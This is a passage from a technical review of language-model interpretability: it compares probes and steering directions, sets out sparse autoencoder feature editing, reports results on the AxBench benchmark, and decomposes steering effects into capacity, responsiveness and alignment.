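Probes and steering directions also need different treatment when a researcher moves them from one model to another. Suppose a matrix M approximately converts activations of model A into activations of model B, and N converts them back, leaving constants aside. A steering direction δ is a displacement of the activation, so in model B it becomes Mδ. To apply A's probe w to an activation of B, one first has to convert the activation back:

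w·h_A ≈ w·(N h_B) = (Nᵀw)·h_B

The transferred probe is therefore Nᵀw. Sadeghi and Becker fitted the conversions on neutral text and tested every ordered pair of their three models. Transferred probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the above-chance AUROC of the receiving model's own probes. Transferred mean differences kept 44 to 93 percent of the steering effect of the receiving model's own mean differences, a lower percentage than for probes in 11 of 12 comparisons.

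These two percentages aren't quite comparable. A probe with an AUROC near 1 can lose much of its separation and still keep most of its AUROC. Transferred probes kept 65 to 79 percent of their separation as measured by d′, and they still led steering in 9 of the 12 comparisons. Nine comparisons were inconclusive by criteria that the researchers had set in advance. The conversions also fitted the concept texts worse than neutral text, which may account for part of the loss in steering.

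A control gives stronger evidence that probes and steering directions are different objects. When Sadeghi and Becker transferred Gemma's mean differences to the other models with the rule for probes, the vectors had almost no useful steering effect (−13 to 7 percent of the effect of those models' own directions). When they used the rule for steering directions, the same vectors reached 62 to 81 percent.

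### One direction for format, several for invented facts

A single direction can sometimes both detect a behavior and control it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the small model Gemma-2-2B-it for JSON, a data format, and it always wrapped its answer in the marks that set off a block of code. A language model scores each token by multiplying that token's output vector with the final activation. The researchers subtracted the output vector for the code mark from the one for an opening brace, which starts an unwrapped JSON answer. Scoring activations along the resulting direction separated wrapped from unwrapped answers. Adding this direction in layers 20 to 25 removed the marks from every answer, though the added vector was only 0.6 percent as long as the activation. None of 100 random directions had any effect.

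The second behaviour they studied was making up facts. They asked the model 50 questions about invented things, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and 50 about real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated the two kinds of question perfectly (AUROC 1.000). The model still made up answers to about 70 percent of the questions about invented things.

The researchers then built two directions from output vectors. The refusal direction contrasted words that begin refusals, such as "No" and "cannot", with words that begin compliant answers, such as "Yes". The detection direction contrasted cautious openings, such as "Unfortunately", with confident ones, such as "Paris". The cosine between them was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. A detector computed as the mean difference between activations for invented and real things had a cosine of −0.06 with the refusal direction.

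Unrelated directions in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Galeone and colleagues treat 0.12 as a small but real alignment because they found values between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models. Overlap between their two word lists may explain part of this alignment. "I" is favoured in both lists and "The" is opposed in both, while "It" is favoured in one and opposed in the other. If all the words had perpendicular output vectors of equal length, this overlap alone would produce a cosine of 0.11. Real output vectors aren't perpendicular, so this is only a rough estimate, but it makes the agreement between models less surprising.

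Pushing along the detection direction cut made-up answers from about 70 to 40 percent. Adding the mean difference backfired and made refusals rarer. Sadeghi and Becker's mean differences may have steered well because they compared different classes. Galeone and colleagues contrasted questions about invented things with questions about real ones, and Gemma usually answers the first kind by making something up. Making an activation more typical of those questions could well produce more made-up answers.

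Sadeghi and Becker ran a similar experiment with classes based on the models' own answers. They asked 4,000 factual questions, sampled six answers to each, and took the mean difference between questions where none of the answers was correct and questions where at least one was. The models had declined to answer most of the questions in the first group, so this direction points towards declining. Steering along it raised the rate of "I don't know" by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where the model's wrong answers varied from sample to sample, but by only 2 to 5 points where the model kept repeating the same wrong answer. For this concept, the best probe did about as well as the mean difference in Qwen and Gemma and did worse only in LLaMA.

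### Why the angle is a poor guide

Galeone and colleagues tested whether the cosine between a detector and a refusal direction predicts if steering will work, and concluded that it does not. When they built a detector for output format from activations, as they had for invented things, its cosine with the direction that controls format was also close to zero, yet format is very easy to steer. The detector and the direction had seemed to agree for format because the researchers had used the same vector for both.

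A concept has many good detectors, which is part of the difficulty. The two detectors for invented things both had an AUROC of about 1, but the cosine between them was 0.11. A researcher's choice of detector could therefore greatly change the reported angle to the refusal direction. The angle doesn't predict a model's ordinary behaviour either. Llama-3.2-1B had a cosine of 0.20, not far from Gemma's, and refused every question about invented things without steering.

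The researchers also tested how well the controlling direction detects each behaviour. Its AUROC was about 1 for format and about 0.7 for refusal. Unlike the angle, this test distinguishes the two cases they studied, but two behaviours are too few to establish a rule.

They also tried a compromise, turning the detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction. On a new set of questions, pushing along this rotated direction raised refusals from 40 to 73 percent for obviously invented names and from 13 to 60 percent for plausible ones, with one mistaken refusal among 55 questions about real things. They didn't test the unrotated direction on these questions. An earlier trial with 20 invented things compared the two, and the unrotated direction led to 85 percent refusals and the rotated one to 90 percent, a difference of one question, so the rotation may account for little of the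 gain.

### Computing a steering direction from a probe

Haufe and colleagues convert a filter into a pattern by using the way activations vary. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, start instead from what a model does with its final activation a. If γ(y) is the output vector of word y, the probability of y is proportional to exp(a·γ(y)), so

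log [P(queen) / P(king)] = a·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

Suppose the difference between the output vectors for "woman" and "man" points in the same direction, p, as the difference for every other such pair. Then p is a probe for whether the next word will be the female one, but it can be a bad direction to add. Adding a vector v changes the log-odds of female over male words in proportion to v·p, and those of French over English words in proportion to v·q, where q is the direction for French. If p = (1, 0) and q = (0.6, 0.8), adding p also makes French words more likely relative to English ones. Adding (0.8, −0.6) instead raises the log-odds of female words 80% as much and leaves those of French words unchanged, because (0.8, −0.6)·q = 0.

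A good steering vector would do this for every concept that can vary independently of gender. Nobody can list them all, so Park and colleagues make an assumption about the vocabulary: in a word drawn from it at random, independent concepts are uncorrelated. Learning that a random word is French, for example, reveals little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. From this they derive the steering vector

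v = Cov(γ)⁻¹p

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary. The same matrix defines what they call the causal inner product, ⟨p, q⟩ = pᵀCov(γ)⁻¹q. It is zero for independent concepts, and if one rescales the space to make it the ordinary inner product, the reading and steering directions coincide.

Haufe's formula multiplies the probe by the covariance of the activations, while this one multiplies it by the inverse covariance of the output vectors. The two formulas agree on the direction for every probe only if these matrices are proportional, and there is no general reason to expect that.

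Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B and found consistent directions for all but one. After the words "Long live the", adding the vector for female made "queen" the most likely continuation, and in the same kind of test it left the choice between "King" and "king" unchanged. At the last layer, however, such a result follows almost entirely from arithmetic. The model does no further computation that could interfere, so the change in log-odds is exactly the dot product of the added vector and the difference between the two words' output vectors.

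The derivation also requires two-valued concepts that one can identify from a single output word, and enough independent concepts to span the whole space. Even then, it leaves one free number per dimension, which Park and colleagues set to 1 because they had no principle for choosing it. They don't address intermediate layers, but Sadeghi and Becker steered slightly before the middle of each network, where many layers still have to process the edited activation.

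Others have questioned the geometry itself. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) points out that a space can't hold more perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. With three independent concepts in two dimensions, changing one must change another. A space of thousands of dimensions can hold far more concepts that are nearly perpendicular, so this objection is stronger against perfect control than against useful control. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the perpendicularity Park and colleagues observed appears almost everywhere, even where it shouldn't. If so, the small side effects in their tests are weak evidence that the inner product captures meaning.

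*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, replaces the fixed covariance with one that depends on the context. Its method, dual steering, considers all final activations that reach a chosen probe score and picks the one whose next-word probabilities have the smallest KL divergence from the original ones. For a small step, this amounts to moving along Cov(γ)⁻¹w again, but with a covariance that weights each word by its current probability instead of equally. In one example, the researchers steered Gemma-3-4B towards third-person verbs after "what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Adding the probe vector itself moved probability to the unrelated word "to" along the way, while dual steering moved it from "maintain" to "maintains".

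The proof that dual steering disturbs other concepts as little as possible holds only if the concept affects all word pairs alike, so that the odds of "mother" against "father" equal those of "sister" against "brother". The proof also doesn't show that the probe detects the intended concept. The earlier "cat" probe actually detects white fur, so steering with it would change the colour of the fur and leave almost everything else alone, including whether the animal is a cat.

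## Dictionaries that rebuild activations

Probes and mean differences give one direction for one concept, and a researcher must first choose the concept and label examples of it. A dictionary contains many directions and needs no labels. It also has a decoder, so a person can edit any score, but the edit may not have the effect that the concept's name suggests.

### Four ways to factor a table of activations

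Suppose we run n images through a network and write each activation as one row of a table A. Fel and colleagues show that several methods for finding concepts look for two smaller tables, U and V, such that

A ≈ UVᵀ

Each column of V is a concept direction, and each row of U holds the concept scores of one image. All the methods try to minimize the squared difference between A and UVᵀ, but they constrain U and V differently. ACE, ICE and CRAFT in the table are methods for explaining image classifiers.

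| Method | Used in | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | ACE | Each row of U has a single 1 and otherwise zeros |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | A variant of ICE | The directions in V have length 1 and are perpendicular |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | ICE, CRAFT | U and V have no negative entries |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | Mostly language models | An encoder computes U from A, with only a few nonzero scores per row |

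K-means sorts the activations into clusters and replaces each one with the centre of its cluster. The rebuilt activation is usually close to real ones, but k-means gives each image only one concept, so it can't represent a striped animal on grass as stripes plus grass.

PCA gives the smallest possible error for a given number of directions, but almost every score is nonzero, and the directions can have negative entries. Negative entries are a problem after a ReLU, a common step in image networks that replaces negative numbers with 0. Suppose a layer with two numbers produces the activations (3, 1) and (1, 3). PCA (without subtracting the mean, as in the formula above) finds the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), and the scores of (3, 1) are 2.83 and 1.41. If we set the score of 2.83 to 0, the decoder returns (1, −1), which the layer cannot produce. The rest of the network then receives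 an activation unlike any it received in training.

Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) rebuilds activations by adding together concept directions, with no negative numbers in the directions or their amounts. The concepts tend to resemble parts of an object, and an image can have several. An edit can still combine parts that never occur together.

Fel and colleagues measured these differences on three image classifiers, using 16,000 images from each of ten classes. The table gives their results for the last layer of ResNet50. Instability is how much the learned directions change across different subsets of the images, and the last column is based on the distance from a rebuilt activation to the nearest real one.

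| Method | Relative error | Scores equal to zero | Instability | Distance from real activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0% | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 44% | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| k-means | 0.66 | 95% | 0.08 | 0.29 |

NMF's error is only slightly larger than PCA's, and its rebuilt activations are as close to real ones as k-means's are, so Fel and colleagues recommend NMF. They left SAEs out of this comparison. An SAE relaxes a different restriction by allowing many more directions in its dictionary than the activation has entries, as long as each activation uses only a few.

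A dictionary can rebuild activations with a small error and still contain concepts that are unimportant to the network. A direction for grass may help to rebuild the activations of St Bernard photos even if grass has no effect on how the network recognises the breed. At the last layer before the class scores, one can calculate a concept's importance exactly. Each class score is a·w plus a constant, where a is the activation and w is the class's weight vector, so a concept with score u and direction v contributes u(v·w). If v is perpendicular to w, the contribution is zero however large u is. Earlier layers have no such formula, so one has to change u and run the network to measure the effect.

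### Editing one score in a sparse autoencoder

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder:

z = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec z + b_dec

Here z is the list of scores and â the rebuilt activation. The function σ sets most scores to zero. One version, TopK, keeps only the K largest scores, and another, JumpReLU, keeps those above a learned threshold. Training commonly minimises ‖a − â‖² plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the scores. Each feature has one set of weights in the encoder, which determines when it is active, and a separate direction in the decoder. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) treat the encoder weights as a filter and the decoder direction as a pattern, in the sense of Haufe and colleagues, so they use the decoder direction for editing.

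Jørgensen and Hansen also give the formulas for a standard edit. In an example without the constants, the activation is (2, 1) and the two features have directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder gives both features a score of 1, and we want to remove the second.

1. Decode the original scores: 1·(1, 0) + 1·(0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, 0.8).
2. Keep the reconstruction error: (2, 1) − (1.6, 0.8) = (0.4, 0.2).
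3. Set the score of the unwanted feature to 0, so that the scores become (1, 0).
4. Decode the edited scores: 1·(1, 0) + 0·(0.6, 0.8) = (1, 0).
5. Add the error back: (1, 0) + (0.4, 0.2) = (1.4, 0.2).
6. Run the rest of the network on (1.4, 0.2) instead of (2, 1).

Because the decoder is linear, these steps reduce to one formula. If the edit changes the score of feature f from z_f to α, and d_f is the feature's direction, then

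a′ = a + (α − z_f)d_f

In the example, this is (2, 1) − (0.6, 0.8). Editing an SAE feature is therefore ordinary steering along its decoder direction, with a strength that depends on the feature's current score.

Suppose the output is a₁ + a₂. It starts at 3 and falls to 1.6 after the edit, a drop of 1.4. If we hadn't added the error back in step 5, the output would have been 1, and we would have attributed a drop of 2 to the feature, although 0.6 of it came from discarding the error. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, instead leave the error out of both runs and compare the output for the edited reconstruction, here 1, with the output for the unedited one, here 2.4. The difference is again 1.4. In a real network the two methods can give different results, because later layers aren't linear and may process a rebuilt activation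 differently from the original.

However, adding the error back can restore part of a concept whose score was set to zero. In the example, the activation (2, 1) is exactly 1.25·(1, 0) + 1.25·(0.6, 0.8), so both scores were too low, which a penalty on the size of the scores encourages. The error (0.4, 0.2) therefore contains 0.25 of each direction. When the score for (0.6, 0.8) is set to zero and the error is added back, the result (1.4, 0.2) still includes 0.25·(0.6, 0.8).

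*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), which examines SAEs in a setting where the true features are known, warns that a decoder direction can match a true feature perfectly while the encoder never activates it when the feature is present. The paper also describes a mistake in an early version of its steering test. In one model, the best-matching direction pointed the opposite way from the true feature. Steering along it pushed the output below zero, where a final ReLU cut it off, so the test reported an effect of exactly 0 even though the direction would have worked with its sign reversed.

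### How often a readable feature can also be edited

An SAE's features start without names, and researchers usually name each one after the inputs that activate it. The name therefore describes what the encoder responds to, but the effect of raising the feature's score depends on its decoder direction and the rest of the network.

Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the readability and steerability of all 65,536 features of an SAE. They had trained it on a late layer of CLIP, an image encoder that supplies the visual input of the chatbot LLaVA. To measure readability, they compared each feature's activity over a set of images with how well each of 1,197 concept names fitted those images. The name that best matched the feature's activity became its label, and the closeness of the match became its score. To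 measure steerability, they gave LLaVA a blank white image, set the feature to a fixed value, decoded the result, and asked for one word describing the image. They then measured how similar LLaVA's answer was in meaning to the feature's label.

Of the 65,536 features, 18.84 percent were above average on both readability and steerability, 19.87 percent only on readability, and 25.03 percent only on steerability. The remaining 36.26 percent were below average on both. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that most features are of little use for explanation or control.

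The two properties are only weakly related in these results. Of the features, 38.7 percent were readable and 43.9 percent were steerable. If the properties were independent, about 17 percent of features (0.387 × 0.439) would have both, which is close to the actual 18.84 percent. The table gives the same comparison for the other models tested and for a lower steerability cut-off, the average score that CLIP's own neurons reach without an SAE.

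| Model | Both | Expected if independent | Steerable among readable features | Steerable among the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with CLIP | 18.8% | 17.0% | 49% | 41% |
| LLaVA with CLIP, lower cut-off | 29.1% | 28.1% | 75% | 71% |
| LLaVA-MORE with DINOv2 | 19.8% | 18.8% | 46% | 42% |
| UnCLIP (image generator) | 11.9% | 14.4% | 45% | 58% |

With so many features, a gap between 49 and 41 percent is unlikely to be chance, but knowing that a feature is readable barely helps predict whether it is steerable. In UnCLIP, readable features were less likely to be steerable than the rest.

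The absolute percentages are hard to interpret because they depend on the cut-offs. Using the average as a cut-off divides features into a higher and a lower group even if all of them steer well or all steer badly. Using the lower cut-off raises the share of features with both properties from 19 to 29 percent for the same SAE. The average steerability was also only 0.232, on a scale where an answer identical to the label would score 1, so a feature can count as steerable without reliably producing its label.

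Steerability also depends on the network that receives the edit. Kulkarni and colleagues compared the steerability of 1,329 concepts they had added to the dictionaries for both LLaVA and UnCLIP, and found a correlation of 0.06 between the two systems. The systems use different versions of CLIP and different layers, which may account for some of the mismatch. Still, a dictionary that is causally usable in one system may not be in another, even if the concept names are the same.

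To make the dictionary more useful, they kept the 30,000 features with the highest combined scores and added new ones for concepts specified by a user. They trained the new part's encoder to match CLIP on which concepts an image contains, and its decoder so that encoding the rebuilt activation would recover those concepts. Average readability rose from 0.154 to 0.244, and average steerability on the white image from 0.203 to 0.250.

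Most of this improvement came from the removal. The retained features had an average steerability of 0.252 on their own, while the added ones averaged 0.219, only slightly above the original dictionary. This may be because the training objective optimizes the decoder to produce concepts that the SAE's own encoder can detect, without using LLaVA or UnCLIP. The added features did fill gaps in the original dictionary, where many names from longer lists of image concepts had matched no feature.

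The link between readability and steering is somewhat stronger for whole dictionaries than for single features. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models. To measure each SAE's readability, they had a judge model describe its features and scored how accurately the model could use those descriptions to predict which new texts would activate them. To measure steering, they amplified features while the language model wrote and had a judge rate the results. The rank correlation between the two was about 0.30 (Kendall's τ), so the more readable SAE also steered better in roughly 65 percent of pairs. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active features per token, but was not distinguishable from zero among those with 160 or more.

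### AxBench: detection and steering on the same concepts

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that compares SAEs with other methods on both tasks. It used two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from Neuronpedia, a website with automatically written labels for the features of public SAEs, so every concept had a feature with a matching label.

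For each concept, a language model wrote training texts for the methods that need labelled data, 144 per concept including texts without it. The detection test included difficult texts that used a related word in another sense. In the steering test, the model followed ten ordinary instructions while each method pushed it to bring in the concept. The researchers chose the strength of each push on five instructions and evaluated it on the other five. A judge model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings:

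score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the score 0, so a method can't score well by repeating the concept's name.

The table shows averages over the four layers. LoRA and LoReFT fine-tune the model (train it further) by adjusting a small number of additional parameters. ReFT-r1, a method by Wu and colleagues, trains one direction for both detection and steering. The last column shows how often each method beat the labelled SAE feature on the same concept, with ties counted as half a win.

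| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) | Wins against SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoReFT | not tested | 0.741 | 89.0% |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE, feature chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 | 50.0% |
| SAE, feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 | 48.8% |
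| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 43.0% |

The probe and the mean difference detected the concepts equally well, but the mean difference steered more than twice as well, which matches the earlier comparison of filters and patterns. All of these methods steered much less well than a prompt that told the model to include the concept. The detection task was also fairly easy, which helps explain the high AUROCs, since a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914.

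The two SAE rows differ in how the feature for each concept was chosen. Detection was poor with the feature that Neuronpedia had labelled, with an AUROC of 0.695. When Wu and colleagues instead searched the dictionary for the feature that best separated their training texts, the AUROC rose to 0.917. The dictionary often contained a much better detector than the feature with the matching label, so many labels were inaccurate even as descriptions. But using the better detectors didn't improve steering at all.

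Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels often describe single words rather than broader ideas, and that the SAE results partly reflect this. Their search for a better detector can't show whether choosing features another way would have improved steering.

### Input features and output features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that researchers had been choosing the wrong features. They first find out which words a feature's decoder direction promotes, by multiplying the direction with the model's output vectors and listing the top 20 tokens. They then calculate two scores. The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that are also on this list. To get the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplify the feature strongly. Let p be the resulting probability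 of the best-ranked token on the list, r its rank among all tokens, and |V| the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the increase in

(1 − r/|V|)·p

compared with the same run without the edit.

One feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B activates on the word "primary", and its direction also promotes "primary". It has an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Moderate amplification has little effect, but strong amplification makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Its direction promotes "hair", and amplifying it turns a sentence about a woman in black clothes into one about a girl whose hair is a mess.

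Arad and colleagues computed input and output scores for 100 random features from every layer of the two Gemma models. Input scores were high in early layers, output scores were high in late layers, and both were low in between. Few features scored high on both, and those that did often promoted a word that goes with the one they were named for. For example, amplifying a late feature for "contact" made the model write about lenses.

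A person may be able to interpret a feature that has an input score of 0. For example, a feature that is active just before the word "hair" would score 0, but the label "the next word is probably hair" would describe it well. Almost no features have both scores, which therefore shows that features tend to respond to different words from those they promote. It is weaker evidence about whether a better description could predict an edit's effect.

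Arad and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B on AxBench using only features whose output score was above a threshold. The table compares their results with Wu and colleagues' results for the same layers.

| Steering score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
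| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, Wu and colleagues | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Much of the two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues report was present before they filtered any features. Their run with all features scored 1.5 times as high as the original at layer 20 and 2.8 times at layer 31. They suggest that a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge may explain this difference. Within their own run, filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31.

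The filter also removes a concept from the SAE's average if the concept's feature has a low output score, while the averages for LoRA, ReFT-r1 and prompting still cover all 500 concepts. The results support the claim that one can tell in advance which SAE features will work for steering, but they don't show that an SAE can steer towards any concept a user chooses as well as ReFT-r1 can.

Wang and colleagues tested a way of selecting features that ignores their names. They amplified each feature and measured how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens changed in either direction. Selecting the features with the largest changes raised the average steering score for Gemma-2-2B from 0.133 to 0.328, compared with 0.233 for features chosen by output score. They kept the subset that steered best for each SAE, which probably inflates the result a little. Many features apparently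 fail to steer the model because amplifying them hardly affects its output.

They also report that after this selection, readability no longer correlates with better steering. But their correlation of −0.07 is between readability and each SAE's percentage improvement over its own starting score. An SAE that steered well from the start has less room for a large percentage gain, so this result doesn't show that readability is irrelevant among the best features.

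### Better labels bring SAEs closer to fine-tuning

Jørgensen and Hansen changed how the features are named. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and treated every SAE feature as a detector for each tag. A feature counted as detecting the tag if it was active on more than a certain share of the post's words. After excluding rare tags and features with an output score below 0.001, they kept the 50 best matches per forum. They then used the edit formula given earlier to fix each chosen feature's score at a high value while Gemma-2-9B answered AxBench instructions.

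For several forums, the steering scores were about as high as the score Wu and colleagues reported for LoRA, though prompting was still better. Features drawn at random with their Neuronpedia labels performed about as badly as in the original benchmark, so a more lenient judge can't explain the improvement.

Easier concepts explain some of the improvement. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels than with Neuronpedia's, probably because "baseball" is a simpler request than many automatically written descriptions. LoRA would probably have scored higher on the new concepts too, but Jørgensen and Hansen compared their SAE results with its published score on the older, harder ones. Their evidence that the features themselves improved comes from the concept ratings alone, where SAE steering was far behind prompting with Neuronpedia's labels but nearly matched it with the new ones. In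 another comparison, their selected features steered better than random ones even when both kept their Neuronpedia labels.

The remaining gap comes mainly from what steering does to the rest of the answer. When Jørgensen and Hansen amplified a "China" feature and asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model wrote a travel guide to Beijing. The judge gave it full marks for the concept and none for following the instruction, so the total was 0. With an "alcohol" feature, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French but added a warning about excessive drinking, and the answer scored 1.5. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering a form of controlled damage that is more useful for research than for products. The judge also made mistakes. For example, it gave a concept rating of 0 to a "training" feature that had filled a drawing of a house with the word "hypertrophy".

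Removing the output score from the selection made little difference to Jørgensen and Hansen's results. This seems to contradict Arad and colleagues, who found that what activates a feature is a poor predictor of how well it steers. But Arad and colleagues looked at the individual tokens that activate a feature most strongly, while Jørgensen and Hansen looked for features that stay active through whole posts on a topic. Features that stay active this way may be more likely to influence what the model writes about, though nobody has tested this explanation directly. The method also didn't steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the SAEs available for it.

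The low scores of SAE features in AxBench were partly due to the choice of features and labels. Some SAE features can be used to control the concepts they are named after, and a test on the model's output can identify many of them. How they compare with fine-tuning is still unknown, since nobody has tested LoRA and well-chosen SAE features on the same concepts. Prompting remained ahead in every comparison on the benchmark.

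When a prompt works better than a feature edit, that matters less for judging whether a concept basis is causally usable than for building a product. Language models learn to follow instructions in training, and a successful prompt doesn't identify the internal direction that carries the concept. A successful edit shows that one named direction can produce the named change. But this evidence applies only to the features that someone has edited, so a few hundred successful edits don't show that a dictionary with 65,536 labels is usable as a whole.

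### Combining features, and looking for them in steering vectors

One concept may also be spread over several features. An SAE can split "mathematics" into features for algebra and geometry, and editing only one of them may have a weak effect. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, edited many features together. They ranked the features by how much they differed between examples with and without the desired behaviour, then added a weighted sum of their decoder directions to the activation. Including similar features from further down the ranking usually helped.

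Steering Llama-2-7B with the mean difference raised the share of successfully detoxified outputs from 63 to 68 percent, and steering with SAE features chosen by their average activity raised it to 81 percent. Including similar features brought it to 85 percent. SAE features had a smaller advantage on Gemma-2-2B, where the mean difference did slightly better on a task about conflicting knowledge. The probe steered Llama-2-7B better than the mean difference did on all three tasks, but Gemma-2-2B on only one.

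An edit that combines many features loses some of the clarity that makes a dictionary attractive. If adding a hundred directions together makes a model less toxic, that is evidence that the set works as a whole, but the label of any single feature may still be wrong.

*Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla, 2026) tested whether a steering vector's main components include the feature for its concept, as one might expect if the vector works by adding that concept. The tests covered 950 concepts from AxBench and computer security, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma-2-2B. Shukla decomposed each vector with an SAE and found the concept's feature among the top 20 in at most 0.4 percent of cases. None of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than chance. Vectors trained by gradient descent changed the model's behaviour most, yet they were almost perpendicular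 to the features for their concepts. The dictionary features that vectors did resemble mostly concerned formatting and syntax.

Shukla concludes that a vector can change behaviour without representing the concept it is named after. That may well be true, but inaccurate feature labels would produce the same result. In AxBench, the feature with the matching label was often a poor detector of its concept, and there is no reason to expect a good steering vector to contain it. Another problem is that SAEs learn to decompose whole activations, while a steering vector is a difference between activations and may need negative amounts of some features, which SAE scores can't represent. Repeating the test with only features that detect their concept well and produce it when amplified would show how much of the failure is due to the labels.

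## What the rest of the network does with an edited activation

A decoder turns edited concept scores into an activation, but the later layers determine how that activation affects the output. In the two-number network, for example, nothing a decoder writes into a₂ affects the output. Larger networks are less predictable, and the same edit may change the output for one input sentence and barely change it for the next, or it may change something else about the output.

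### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

Shafran and Geva derived a formula for how a small edit changes a language model's next token. They represent a concept by a set of tokens, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal. Let r be a list with a 1 for each of these tokens and a 0 for every other token, and let p be the model's next-token probabilities. The total probability of the concept's tokens is r·p.

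A language model first computes a score for each token, called a logit, and then converts the logits z into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The effect of adding a vector v to the activation follows in four steps:

1. The logits change by approximately Δz = Jv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation.
2. The probabilities change by approximately Δpᵢ = pᵢ(Δzᵢ − m), where m = Σⱼ pⱼΔzⱼ is the average change in the logits, weighted by probability. A token becomes more likely only if its logit rises by more than this average.
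3. Adding up the concept's tokens gives Σᵢ rᵢpᵢΔzᵢ − (Σᵢ rᵢpᵢ)m. This is the covariance between r and Δz for a token drawn with probabilities p.
4. A covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

change in the concept's probability ≈ σ(Jv) · σ(r) · corr(r, Jv)

Shafran and Geva call σ(Jv) the capacity. It measures how much the edit moves the logits relative to one another. They call σ(r) the responsiveness. It equals √(P(1 − P)), where P is the concept's current probability, so it is largest at P = 0.5 and close to zero when the concept is nearly impossible or nearly certain. They call the correlation the alignment, and it is high if the logits that rise are those of the concept's tokens.

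Suppose the vocabulary consists of "green", "blue" and "red", with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and we want to promote "green".

| Change in the logits (green, blue, red) | Capacity | Responsiveness | Alignment | Product | Exact change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| (0.1, 0, 0) | 0.04 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
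| (1, 3, 0) | 1.30 | 0.40 | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.12 |
| (1, 0, 0), if "green" starts at 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Raising the logit of "green" by 1 and that of "blue" by 3 makes "green" less likely, even though its logit rose. A push that raises the probability of "green" by 0.20 when it starts at 0.2 raises it by only 0.02 when it starts at 0.01. Capacity is also lower in the second case because it weights tokens by their probability, so the factors aren't fully independent. The formula is accurate for small edits but only approximate for large ones.

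### How the factors behave in language models

Shafran and Geva tested the formula on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with 50 concepts such as expressions of trust and geographic locations. They had another language model write texts with and without each concept, and used the tokens that occurred only in the texts with the concept as its token set. They then took 16,000 passages of web text, added the concept's mean difference at one of the last eight tokens, and measured the change in the concept's probability at the last token.

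They compared the top and bottom quarters of cases on each factor. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84 percent and low responsiveness by 95 percent, while low alignment could make the concept less likely than before the edit. For a small edit, this follows from the formula, since a product is small if one of its factors is. So the experiment mainly confirms that the formula still gives useful predictions for edits of a realistic size. Their separate measurements of the factors reveal more about the models.

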